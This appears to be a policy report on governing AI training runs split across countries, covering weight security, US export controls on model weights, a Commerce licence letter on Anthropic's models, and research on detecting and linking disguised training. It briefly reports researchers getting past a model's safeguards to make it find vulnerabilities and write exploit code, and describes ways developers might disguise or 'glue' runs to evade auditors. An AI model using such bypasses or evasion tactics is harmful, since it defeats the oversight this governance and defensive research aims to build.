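| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

"Securing AI Model Weights" concluded that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would need help from national security agencies. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems and giving fewer people access. These measures are harder to apply to a mobile run, because in most of the distributed experiments every site held a full copy of the model, and a sequential run leaves a copy at each site unless someone deletes it.

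Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced stronger protection, similar to RAND's third level, for its most capable model. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. One measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Copying a very large file over a slow connection takes a long time, so a thief may be caught before finishing. A developer that wants to move a checkpoint to another country needs the fast outgoing connection that this measure is meant to prevent.

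### ECCN 4E091

The diffusion rule of January 2025 created the first US export control written specifically for model weights. It added them to the control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the weights of the most advanced American models to leave the country only under strict security conditions. Its rule required a licence for exports to any country, but made exceptions because American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. The rule applied similar conditions to advanced chips so that a country couldn't avoid the control on weights by buying enough hardware to train its own model.

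According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 4E091 covered the "parameters" of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and counted any value learned during training as a parameter. It excluded models whose weights had already been published.

The threshold could also rise. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the control didn't apply to a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a company had released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt. Restricting those models would then have had little benefit for the government, but the rule also meant that a foreign developer could have raised the American threshold by publishing a large model.

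#### A checkpoint finished abroad

The rule also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. The law firm King & Spalding notes that it applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. Lawyers call this kind of control a foreign direct product rule.

Suppose country A in the earlier example is the United States. The developer performs 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations there, sends the checkpoint to country B and performs another 7.2 × 10²⁵ there. The table shows how 4E091 would probably have applied, assuming both stages counted towards one total.

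| What happens to the weights | Operations so far | Licence needed under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the checkpoint from the US to country B | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | No, because it is below the threshold |
| The developer finishes the model and keeps it in country B | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No, because it exports and transfers nothing |
| The developer sends the finished weights to another foreign country | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes, if the chips used American technology and no exception applied |
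| The developer sends them after somebody has published a model trained with more operations | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No |

The developer could have moved the run out of the United States without a licence, but the finished weights would have come under American law in country B. The foreign direct product rule reduced the advantage of splitting a run, but would have been hard to enforce. The United States would have needed to know that the developer had passed the threshold in another country, and the developer could then have sent the weights anywhere in minutes.

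A foreign company could also have trained its model on rented chips inside the United States, in which case downloading the finished weights would have been the export. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised American cloud providers to ask whether a customer intended to export its model, because they might otherwise help the customer break the rules.

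This would have partly covered a gap in section 744.24, which doesn't apply to Chinese companies that rent chips in Virginia. Now that 4E091 and the diffusion rule's other provisions are gone, neither the rental nor the download requires a licence under those two controls.

#### Which cases 4E091 would have covered

Even if 4E091 had been enforced, it would have missed several of the reported cases. The Chinese developer that used 300 servers in Malaysia had probably performed less than a tenth of the threshold amount of computation before the story appeared. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, and Moonshot planned to publish those of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. ByteDance's Doubao is closed, but its training compute isn't public. The control was designed mainly to keep the best closed American models from leaving, and was much less suited to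 stopping Chinese developers from bringing their own models home.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the diffusion rule. The November 2026 rule deleted 4E091 and, according to Holland & Knight, the foreign direct product rule for weights. Because no exporter ever had to obey 4E091, its history provides no evidence of how well a control on weights works.

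### The licence letter for Mythos and Fable

While 4E091 was still formally in the regulations, the government restricted two models by a different method. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defence partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to tell Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to foreign nationals.

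The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

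Anthropic later said the letter was prompted by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions another explanation, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

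The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

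In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, according to a letter described by DW. Anthropic says it also committed to giving government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Because the letter applies to one company, the government doesn't have to write a general rule or invite public comments. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

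Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers see some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person.

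They also distinguish the letter from 4E091, the earlier rule, which covered weights. The letter covered "models" and treated answering a foreign user's request as an export, though Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that leading American companies keep their weights in the United States while people worldwide use the models.

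Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model like Fable over the internet is probably not an export, because the user sees only the model's answers. US regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that the technology must actually be revealed, and that potential access to it isn't enough.

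The government could reply that a model's answers gradually reveal the technology, because a competitor can use many of them to train a similar model. The article compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By analogy, every answer shouldn't count as an export just because a competitor could use answers to imitate the model.

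The legal argument is much stronger for the weights themselves. The same article accepts that giving someone access to weights probably does release technology. Under the deemed export rules, if a developer trains a controlled model entirely in California and a Canadian engineer there can read its checkpoints, the developer might need a licence even though no data leaves the building. A developer with international staff could have difficulty training a controlled model anywhere.

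Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide whether access to a model is an export.

#### What the letter could do about a moving run

The wording would seem to have required Anthropic to get a licence to send Fable's weights to a cluster in another country, even one it rented itself. It wouldn't clearly have covered an unfinished checkpoint of the company's next model, because the letter named only two models. To cover the checkpoint, the government would have had to know about the new run and send another letter.

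A letter can take effect within hours, while BIS took 18 months to formally repeal the diffusion rule after announcing that it wouldn't enforce it. However, a letter works only if the government already knows which company to address and has authority over it. A letter to Anthropic immediately restricted two important models, but the government couldn't have sent a similar one to an unknown developer using a Malaysian subsidiary.

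As a more predictable alternative, Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could put models with specified technical characteristics into a temporary category of its control list, so that all developers could see which models concern the agency. For mobile runs, the category would also need to cover unfinished checkpoints. Otherwise, developers could export a model shortly before it met the criteria.

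### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

Copyright law raises a similar problem when a developer trains abroad on material that it might not be allowed to copy at home. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, saying that the company had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

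Getty continued with a claim about the finished model, arguing that its weights were an "infringing copy" of protected works. British law prohibits importing such copies, which can include articles made abroad if making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. If Getty were right, a developer that trained a model in a country with permissive copyright law would still face liability when it brought the weights to Britain.

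The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November 2025. The judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, so weights weren't exempt merely because they were sent over the internet. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights weren't an infringing copy, because training had changed them without ever storing copies of the pictures in them. In December she allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

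The result depends on what the weights contain. A week after the London judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court treated the lyrics fixed in the weights as copies. On that reasoning, a developer could be liable for bringing weights that contain memorised works into a country, even if the training took place legally elsewhere.

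The EU has also tried to make the place of training less important. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with European copyright law. According to a recital, which explains the Act but isn't itself binding, this duty applies to any model placed on the European market, wherever it was trained. Like the compute threshold, the duty depends on the provider and the market, so the authorities don't have to show that the weights are illegal copies.

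### Arguments for and against controlling weights

A control on weights could apply to every kind of mobile run, because each involves sending weights, or updates to them, across a border. It would apply even if no American company had made or sold the developer's chips. It could also reduce the benefit of renting chips abroad without preventing foreign data centres from serving ordinary customers.

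Weights are harder to control than chips, partly because copying them takes nothing away from the original holder. An exporter that sends 1,000 chips abroad has 1,000 fewer, and the buyer can use them for only so much work at a time. If a developer sends weights abroad, both sides have the whole model and can make more copies. Weights are also harder to track. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but a person can carry weights through an airport on a drive or send them in encrypted form.

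Governments also can't take back a copy as easily as they can withdraw a service. Lutnick's letter ended access to Fable within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If a foreign company had already downloaded the weights, Anthropic couldn't have switched off its copy. The best time to control weights is therefore before they leave, so security at the developer's site matters more than anything customs officers do.

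#### Open release

Once a developer publishes model weights, governments can no longer control where they go. Both 4E091 and the export regulations in general exclude published material, and a licence requirement could not recover copies already downloaded. The value of controlling closed weights therefore depends on how much better they are than the best published ones.

Tests of Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, provide a measurement for cyberattacks:

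| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Software flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |

The testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards, which makes the comparison less relevant to ordinary users but more relevant to theft, because a thief could run the weights without them. On these tests, stolen closed weights would still have given an attacker a considerable advantage over published weights in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is narrowing, so each set of closed weights probably needs protection for only a limited time.

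#### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would take up about 20 GB, a fortieth of the size of Llama's weights. Sending them would also look much like ordinary business, since a commercial service has to send text to its customers. A strict limit on outgoing data might stop someone from stealing weights, but a company can't apply it to the service it sells.

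But distillation doesn't replace the rest of training. The White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, but Fable was available to the public for less than three weeks in total before K3's release. Moonshot might have used answers from that period to improve a model it had already largely trained. It could hardly have collected them first and then pre-trained a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Even if the accusation is true, Moonshot still needed a large cluster and months of its own computation.

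Distillation therefore weakens controls on model weights but does not make them pointless. A company that steals the weights gets the whole model and needs only enough chips to run it. If it instead trains its own model on the original's answers, it gets part of the original's abilities and needs enough chips for the training, so restrictions on computing power still affect it.

American controls on weights also depend on where a model is trained. They cover models trained in the United States, but they apply to a model that a Chinese company trains in Malaysia only if American law extends to weights made on American-designed chips. The foreign direct product rule for weights gave American law that reach, but BIS has now deleted the rule. For such a run, the United States has only its controls on the chips and on who may rent them.

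## Studies of detecting and linking the parts of a run

Laws that count compute over a whole training run depend on what developers report. To check a report, a regulator would have to establish that a group of chips was training a model and that this work belonged to the same run as work done elsewhere. Researchers have used real hardware to test ways of recognising training. Their work on linking two workloads consists mostly of arguments and designs, though experiments on small models support some parts of it.

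### Recognising training from ordinary readings

A cloud provider normally can't look at a customer's code or data, but it can measure how the chips are working. In April 2026, Ansari reported that programs had recognised AI training from such measurements with 95% accuracy when customers didn't try to hide it, but that nobody had systematically tested the programs on customers who did. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

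Telemetry consists of the measurements a machine automatically reports about its own operation. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these measurements once a second, covering processor activity, memory, power, temperature and data transfer. Recent Nvidia chips supply them without slowing the customer's work or revealing anything about the model's weights or data.

The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. The chips trained a model in 867 runs, ran a finished one in 352, and did other work in 185, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

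Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types, examined 30 seconds of readings at a time and was right in 98.2% of cases. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. They present these as results for undisguised runs, but the calculation covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all the disguised ones.

Training leaves a physical trace because it requires calculating gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as passing the data through the model. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much computation per token as running the finished model. A developer can spread this work out or mix it with other work, but can't omit it. However, a single snapshot isn't enough to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of calculation to memory traffic in 286 setups that involved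 no training, and 35% fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, most alarms could be false, because most work in many data centres isn't training. Suppose a provider examines 10,000 half-minute samples, of which 100 come from training. The classifier would correctly flag 99 of those and wrongly flag 303 of the others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The provider could reduce false alarms by ignoring small jobs and waiting for an alarm to persist for hours. But if the classifier wrongly flags a job once, it will probably do so again, so repeated samples from the same job add less certainty than independent samples would.

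#### What makes detection worse

The classifier is less accurate on unfamiliar disguises. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and then retrained the classifier on them. Before it had seen any disguised runs, the classifier missed one family completely and others most of the time. After retraining, it recognised every family it had seen. It averaged 95.2% on disguises it hadn't seen, which would matter more to a regulator. When a disguise's designer could study the classifier, detection of unseen disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. A regulator would therefore want to keep the classifier secret and update it often.

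Hardware missing from a classifier's training data was less of a problem. A classifier trained on eight of the nine GPU models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth when nobody disguised the work, but one trained only on a consumer chip was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

Training on several GPUs was harder to hide than training on one, because the GPUs have to exchange data in a distinctive pattern. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, even when the disguises weren't in its training data. This is encouraging for detecting frontier runs, but the largest test used eight GPUs in one machine, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384. The study covered only Nvidia chips, and real data centres do a wider variety of work than the study tested, which could cause more false alarms.

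The results also assume that the readings are genuine. When a developer rents chips, the provider takes the readings, so the developer can't easily change them. But a data centre owner who is hiding a run from an inspector could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say that detection would then need tamper-resistant hardware, which they leave for others to develop.

The classifier needs only seconds of data, so it could recognise training at both sites of a sequential run. But it wouldn't show which model was training, how much computation had already gone into it or whether its weights had come from another country.

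### Adding up a customer's workloads

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study how to connect workloads. They define compute structuring as splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation. The term comes from finance, where criminals divide a large payment into small ones that banks don't have to report. A developer might split a run into successive stages, train at several sites at once, or disguise training as other work. They consider successive stages the easiest, since the technical work hardly changes and the developer only has to arrange the moves.

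In the first of the proposed method's two parts, a provider sorts each workload by its total computation, its speed and the speed of the connections between machines. The provider labels a workload "training" if the customer declares it as training or if all three figures are high, and "potentially training" if only one or two are high. The cutoff for high total computation has to be well below the legal threshold, because several smaller workloads may add up to a large one. The suggested cutoff is 10²⁴ operations for a legal threshold of 10²⁶.

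The provider or a regulator then examines all of a customer's possible training together:

1. It adds up workloads that followed one another.
2. It adds up workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It combines the two totals, in case the customer used both methods.
4. If the total computation or the average speed is too high, it marks the customer for inspection.

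The speed limit is meant to catch customers who haven't yet reached the compute threshold. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a frontier model within the limit would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. If training took 10²⁶ operations, spreading it over three years would mean a limit of about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is roughly the output of 2,600 H100s at the speed Meta achieved.

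The method therefore finds large customers more reliably than it finds divided runs. A company that trained ten unrelated models on 3,000 H100s would exceed the limit, just like a company that trained one model in ten stages, because the calculation does not check whether the weights from one workload went into the next. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but the inspector would still have to establish whether the workloads were connected.

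They go through the possible cases to argue that the method works, and they report no experiments. Their argument is strongest for successive stages, where the total computation stays the same however a developer divides it. The method also needs providers to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the defence against structuring "collapses" if customers can disguise their work, and they built their classifier partly to address this problem.

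When sites train simultaneously, the method depends on traffic between them. Seferis and Fist expect that frontier-scale training would still need large, regular exchanges even if traffic fell a thousandfold. They acknowledge that the method would fail if sites could train almost independently and combine their results at the end. Compression has improved since the experiments they cite. A participant in Covenant-72B sent about 2 GB every 20 minutes, an average of 13 Mbit/s, although it had to download much more. The amount of traffic is therefore a weaker clue than it was, but its regularity may still help.

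### Providers in countries that don't cooperate

In the earlier example, a developer performed 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations in country A and 7.2 × 10²⁵ in country B. The total exceeds 10²⁶ but neither part does, so the two providers can see that the run crossed that line only if they share records. Each provider might notice a transfer of more than five terabytes, which leaves A when the first stage ends and reaches B before the second begins. But a new run also starts with a large transfer, since the training text is usually about ten times as large as a checkpoint. The provider in B couldn't tell from the file sizes alone whether it was hosting a new run or the second stage of an old one.

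Seferis and Fist therefore assume that providers report large workloads to each other or to a central body. They consider this technically easy because fewer than ten providers are capable of frontier training, and these could exchange customer codes instead of names. But the providers would have to give the same customer the same code. The Chinese developer in Malaysia first used a subsidiary in Singapore and then a Malaysian company. The codes would match only if the providers traced both companies to the same owner, as the know-your-customer checks in the US rule are meant to do.

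Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the main obstacle is political. They suggest that providers might share information voluntarily before governments agree on a system. That seems plausible for two large American companies. But a data centre that earns much of its income from developers avoiding another country's rules has little reason to take part, and its government could forbid it from sharing information.

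The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and a provider would check the notice before supplying the chips. The provider in country B could then ask for a notice covering the whole run, but a provider outside the system wouldn't. The board considers the system technically feasible, but warns that developers can get around checks on where chips are by renting capacity in other jurisdictions.

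If country B refuses to cooperate, the government of country A can still demand the developer's records, or ask the provider in A where the checkpoint went. It might also get records from a company that operates data centres in both countries, unless B's law prevents that. It would have the most difficulty with a data centre in B owned by a local company or the state.

### A record that travels with the checkpoint

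A developer could instead keep a record of the run and hand it over at each new site. The record would rely on cryptographic hashes, a more secure form of the checksums that engineers compare after a transfer. Any change to a file gives it a completely different hash. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, so a developer can publish the hash of a model without revealing its weights.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using hashes to monitor training. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally, at random times, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a hash of it where the owner couldn't alter it. The developer would keep a training transcript of the data, settings and a series of saved weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that explained each hash. They would treat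 any hash the developer couldn't explain as a sign of guilt.

The number of inspections depends on how large a share of the owner's chips the run uses. Suppose a run uses n of C chips for T days, and each chip stores f hashes a day on average. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a hash from the run is

q = (n/C)(1 − e^(−fT)).

To find at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors need to examine

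s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. If a run uses 16,384 of an owner's 100,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, then q is about 16%. Inspectors would have to examine 14 chips for a 90% chance of success.

If the same run is split equally between two owners in different countries, each with 100,000 chips, and inspectors can visit only one owner, their chance of finding the run with 14 inspections falls to 68%. They would need 29 inspections for a 90% chance. To deal with such pooling, Shavit proposes inspecting all owners together as if they were one. He estimated that finding any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes that every country with many chips admits the inspectors.

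A hash from before a sequential run reached the legal threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Inspectors who found hashes only in country A would have evidence of a legal run. To prove a violation, they would need a hash from a later stage and a transcript tracing it back to the first one.

#### Tests of training transcripts

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested ways to check whether a training transcript is genuine. The most direct is to retrain from one saved checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the saved version. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so an auditor can do this only for a few segments.

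They also found a cheaper test. A model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. For a piece of text d and weights W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

If the developer trained on d between two checkpoints, M usually jumps at the second one and then slowly declines. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and in published models with up to 1 billion. With a sample of 1% of the data, the test takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting any repeated segments. For a stage of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the whole Covenant-72B run used and would take a thousand H100s 18 days.

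The method derives the random seed from hashes of the training data to stop a developer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. Changing a single data item changes both. If the data arrives in batches, the developer can calculate a new seed for each batch, so every stage of a sequential run could have its own seed.

The memory test can't detect training on extra text that the developer never declared, but repeating a segment of the training can. Both checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during the run, so nobody can commit to it in advance. Choi and colleagues trained their models on four GPUs and didn't move a run between sites.

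Several newer methods deal with the fact that repeated training rarely gives exactly the same numbers:

- *SciCheck* (2026) distinguishes between whole runs and short stretches. Two honest runs with different random starts end with different weights, so there is no single right answer to compare with. But an auditor who has the recorded starting state and batches can repeat a few steps and get the same result, apart from rounding.
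- *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and allows for the small differences that honest training produces. It treats zero-knowledge proofs, which could prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, as still too expensive for routine training of large models.
- *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning into blocks and repeats some of them in a protected part of a computer that the owner can't read. Auditors can check the blocks separately and in any order, so they could check blocks from several sites at once.

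### Three stages and one total

Suppose the run in the earlier example, with 400 billion weights and 50 trillion tokens, passed through three countries instead of two. The table shows a record of the weights at the start and end of each stage, with the hashes shortened to four characters.

| Country | Tokens | Hash at start | Hash at end | FLOP in this stage | FLOP so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
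| A | 15 trillion | 7c1e | 93af | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 20 trillion | 93af | 2d08 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 15 trillion | 2d08 | e57b | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Stage A's final hash matches stage B's first, and B's final hash matches C's first. An auditor can therefore add up the compute used in the three stages and see that the run passed 10²⁶ FLOP in country C. To rule out an earlier stage, the auditor can recreate stage A's starting weights from the random seed and check that their hash is 7c1e. The countries don't need to exchange the weights for any of this.

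If country B withheld its record, A's would end with 93af and C's would begin with 2d08. The auditor could tell that the model in C had already had some training, because its starting weights didn't come from a random seed. But the auditor couldn't calculate how much, or show that the model came from A. The stages in A and C add up to only 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Harmless changes can also stop the hashes from matching. A cluster with a different number of chips needs different files, and rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits changes nearly every number. The developer would have to calculate the hash from the complete weights in an agreed order and format. If the hashes still differed, an auditor could compare the weights directly to see whether they were almost the same, but would need access to the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret.

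#### Checking the computation inside a stage

Matching hashes show that the stages connect, but not that the developer reported the right number of tokens. If stage B has 1,000 saved segments and the developer has falsified 5% of them, an auditor who repeats 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. This takes 6% of the stage's computation, or about five days on a cluster like Meta's.

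Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for the check but require more storage. To repeat a segment accurately, the auditor needs the full checkpoint from its start, including the optimizer state. At 5.6 TB each, 1,000 checkpoints take up 5.6 petabytes, and 100,000 take up 560 petabytes. To avoid storing so many, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a segment chosen by the auditor, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor then checks only some of the shorter pieces.

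A developer could also "glue" two runs by switching to the weights of another, undeclared run in the middle of a segment. The hashes at both ends of the segment would still match their neighbours. In a run of 1,000 segments, only one would be false, so 60 random checks would have a 6% chance of finding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends running tests that need little compute on every segment. When Choi and colleagues glued two GPT-2 runs, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later model had not memorized the training text used before it. Both signs were easy to see, but the test involved only a small model.

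A distributed run needs a more complicated record. With a method such as DiLoCo, the record would have to link each site's result to the weights that all sites started the round with, and the auditor would have to add up the work of all sites in every round. If one country refused to supply its part of the record, the auditor couldn't recalculate the combined weights for any round that included that country.

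#### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Records of declared runs can also help regulators find undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator lists what its chips did and shows that too little time remains for a forbidden run. If the operator of a cluster of 16,384 H100s proves how the chips were used for 85 days out of 90, the cluster could have performed at most about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the other five days at Meta's speed. A regulator would have to add up the unexplained time at all sites, since a sequential run could use a little at each one in turn.

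Such accounting also makes it harder to forge a transcript, because any large amount of computation used for the forgery would have to be accounted for too. But checking the declared work means repeating parts of it, which requires the weights and data, and rival countries won't readily give these to each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes repeating the work in a data centre that all parties trust, which it calls "a tall order".

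### Location checks, link limits and guarantee processors

Special hardware could produce some of this evidence without relying on the data centre's owner. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones could be built without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it. The table gives his ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to a moving run.

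| Mechanism | What it could do for a moving run | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising training from provider data | Show that a site is training | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
| Physical inspection | Confirm which chips a site has | Currently deployable |
| Chip location checks | Show which country a chip is in | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
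| Training transcripts | Connect the stages and check the computation | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Count operations and sign the record | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links between clusters | Slow simultaneous training | Near-term for equipment outside the chip; speculative on the chip |

#### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the server. Ansari cites work estimating that several dozen servers could cover the world for under $1 million over several years. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different place.

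Location checks would help most in a case like Megaspeed's, where investigators want to know whether chips moved from South-east Asia to China. They would help much less with an offshore or sequential run, because the chips never move. The checks could correctly show that every chip was in Malaysia while a company in Shanghai was using them.

#### Limits on links

A government could also require that chips communicate at high speed only within an approved group. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a US request for public comment, would limit connections outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second, or 8 Gbit/s. That would make ordinary training across groups impractical, but simulations by Charles and colleagues suggest that low-communication training would still work.

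*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a far stricter limit. The outside connection of a group of 128 chips might be only fast enough to carry the text that a finished model reads and writes. A group producing 100,000 tokens a second would need about 3.2 Mbit/s. Sending the 5.67 TB Llama checkpoint at that speed would take more than five months, so the limit would obstruct sequential runs as well. Someone could still carry the checkpoint out on hard drives, as the engineers in Malaysia did with their results. The 128 chips would take more than 20 years to do the Llama run by themselves.

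Such a strict limit would also prevent much legitimate scientific computing. Ansari found no study of which limit would stop frontier training while allowing other large calculations.

#### Guarantee processors

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Engineers would put a second processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secret keys if someone tries to open it. This guarantee processor would monitor the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip. It could count operations, record hashes of the weights and sign the result, so the record in the three-stage example wouldn't depend on the developer's honesty. Nobody has yet established how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

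Rival governments would also have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design that experts from several countries develop together, or two processors in each device, one from each bloc, which must always agree. To catch sabotage during manufacture, inspectors could take apart one device in every thousand. They would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if an attacker had altered 1,000, but less than a 10% chance if the attacker had altered only 100. Sampling would therefore protect better against a secret training cluster than against theft of a model, for which one altered device might be enough.

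Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms and another four years before enough chips had them. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility" for a version that rival states could use.

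The system could be useful without withstanding every attack. Ansari argues that a state could probably break into individual chips in a laboratory, but not into thousands of them without leaving traces. He considers a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture more dangerous, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

### "Just distributed computing"

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach. According to Ansari, he regards the computing behind AI as "just distributed computing". In his view, regulators could govern something so general only if they controlled all the networked computers in the world, which he considers unrealistic. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

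Mueller is right that the hardware has many uses. Shavit said in 2023 that he knew of no straightforward way to tell whether an AI chip was training a model or simulating the climate, so he proposed exempting some chips from monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari have since shown that ordinary readings can usually tell the two apart, at least on machines with up to eight GPUs.

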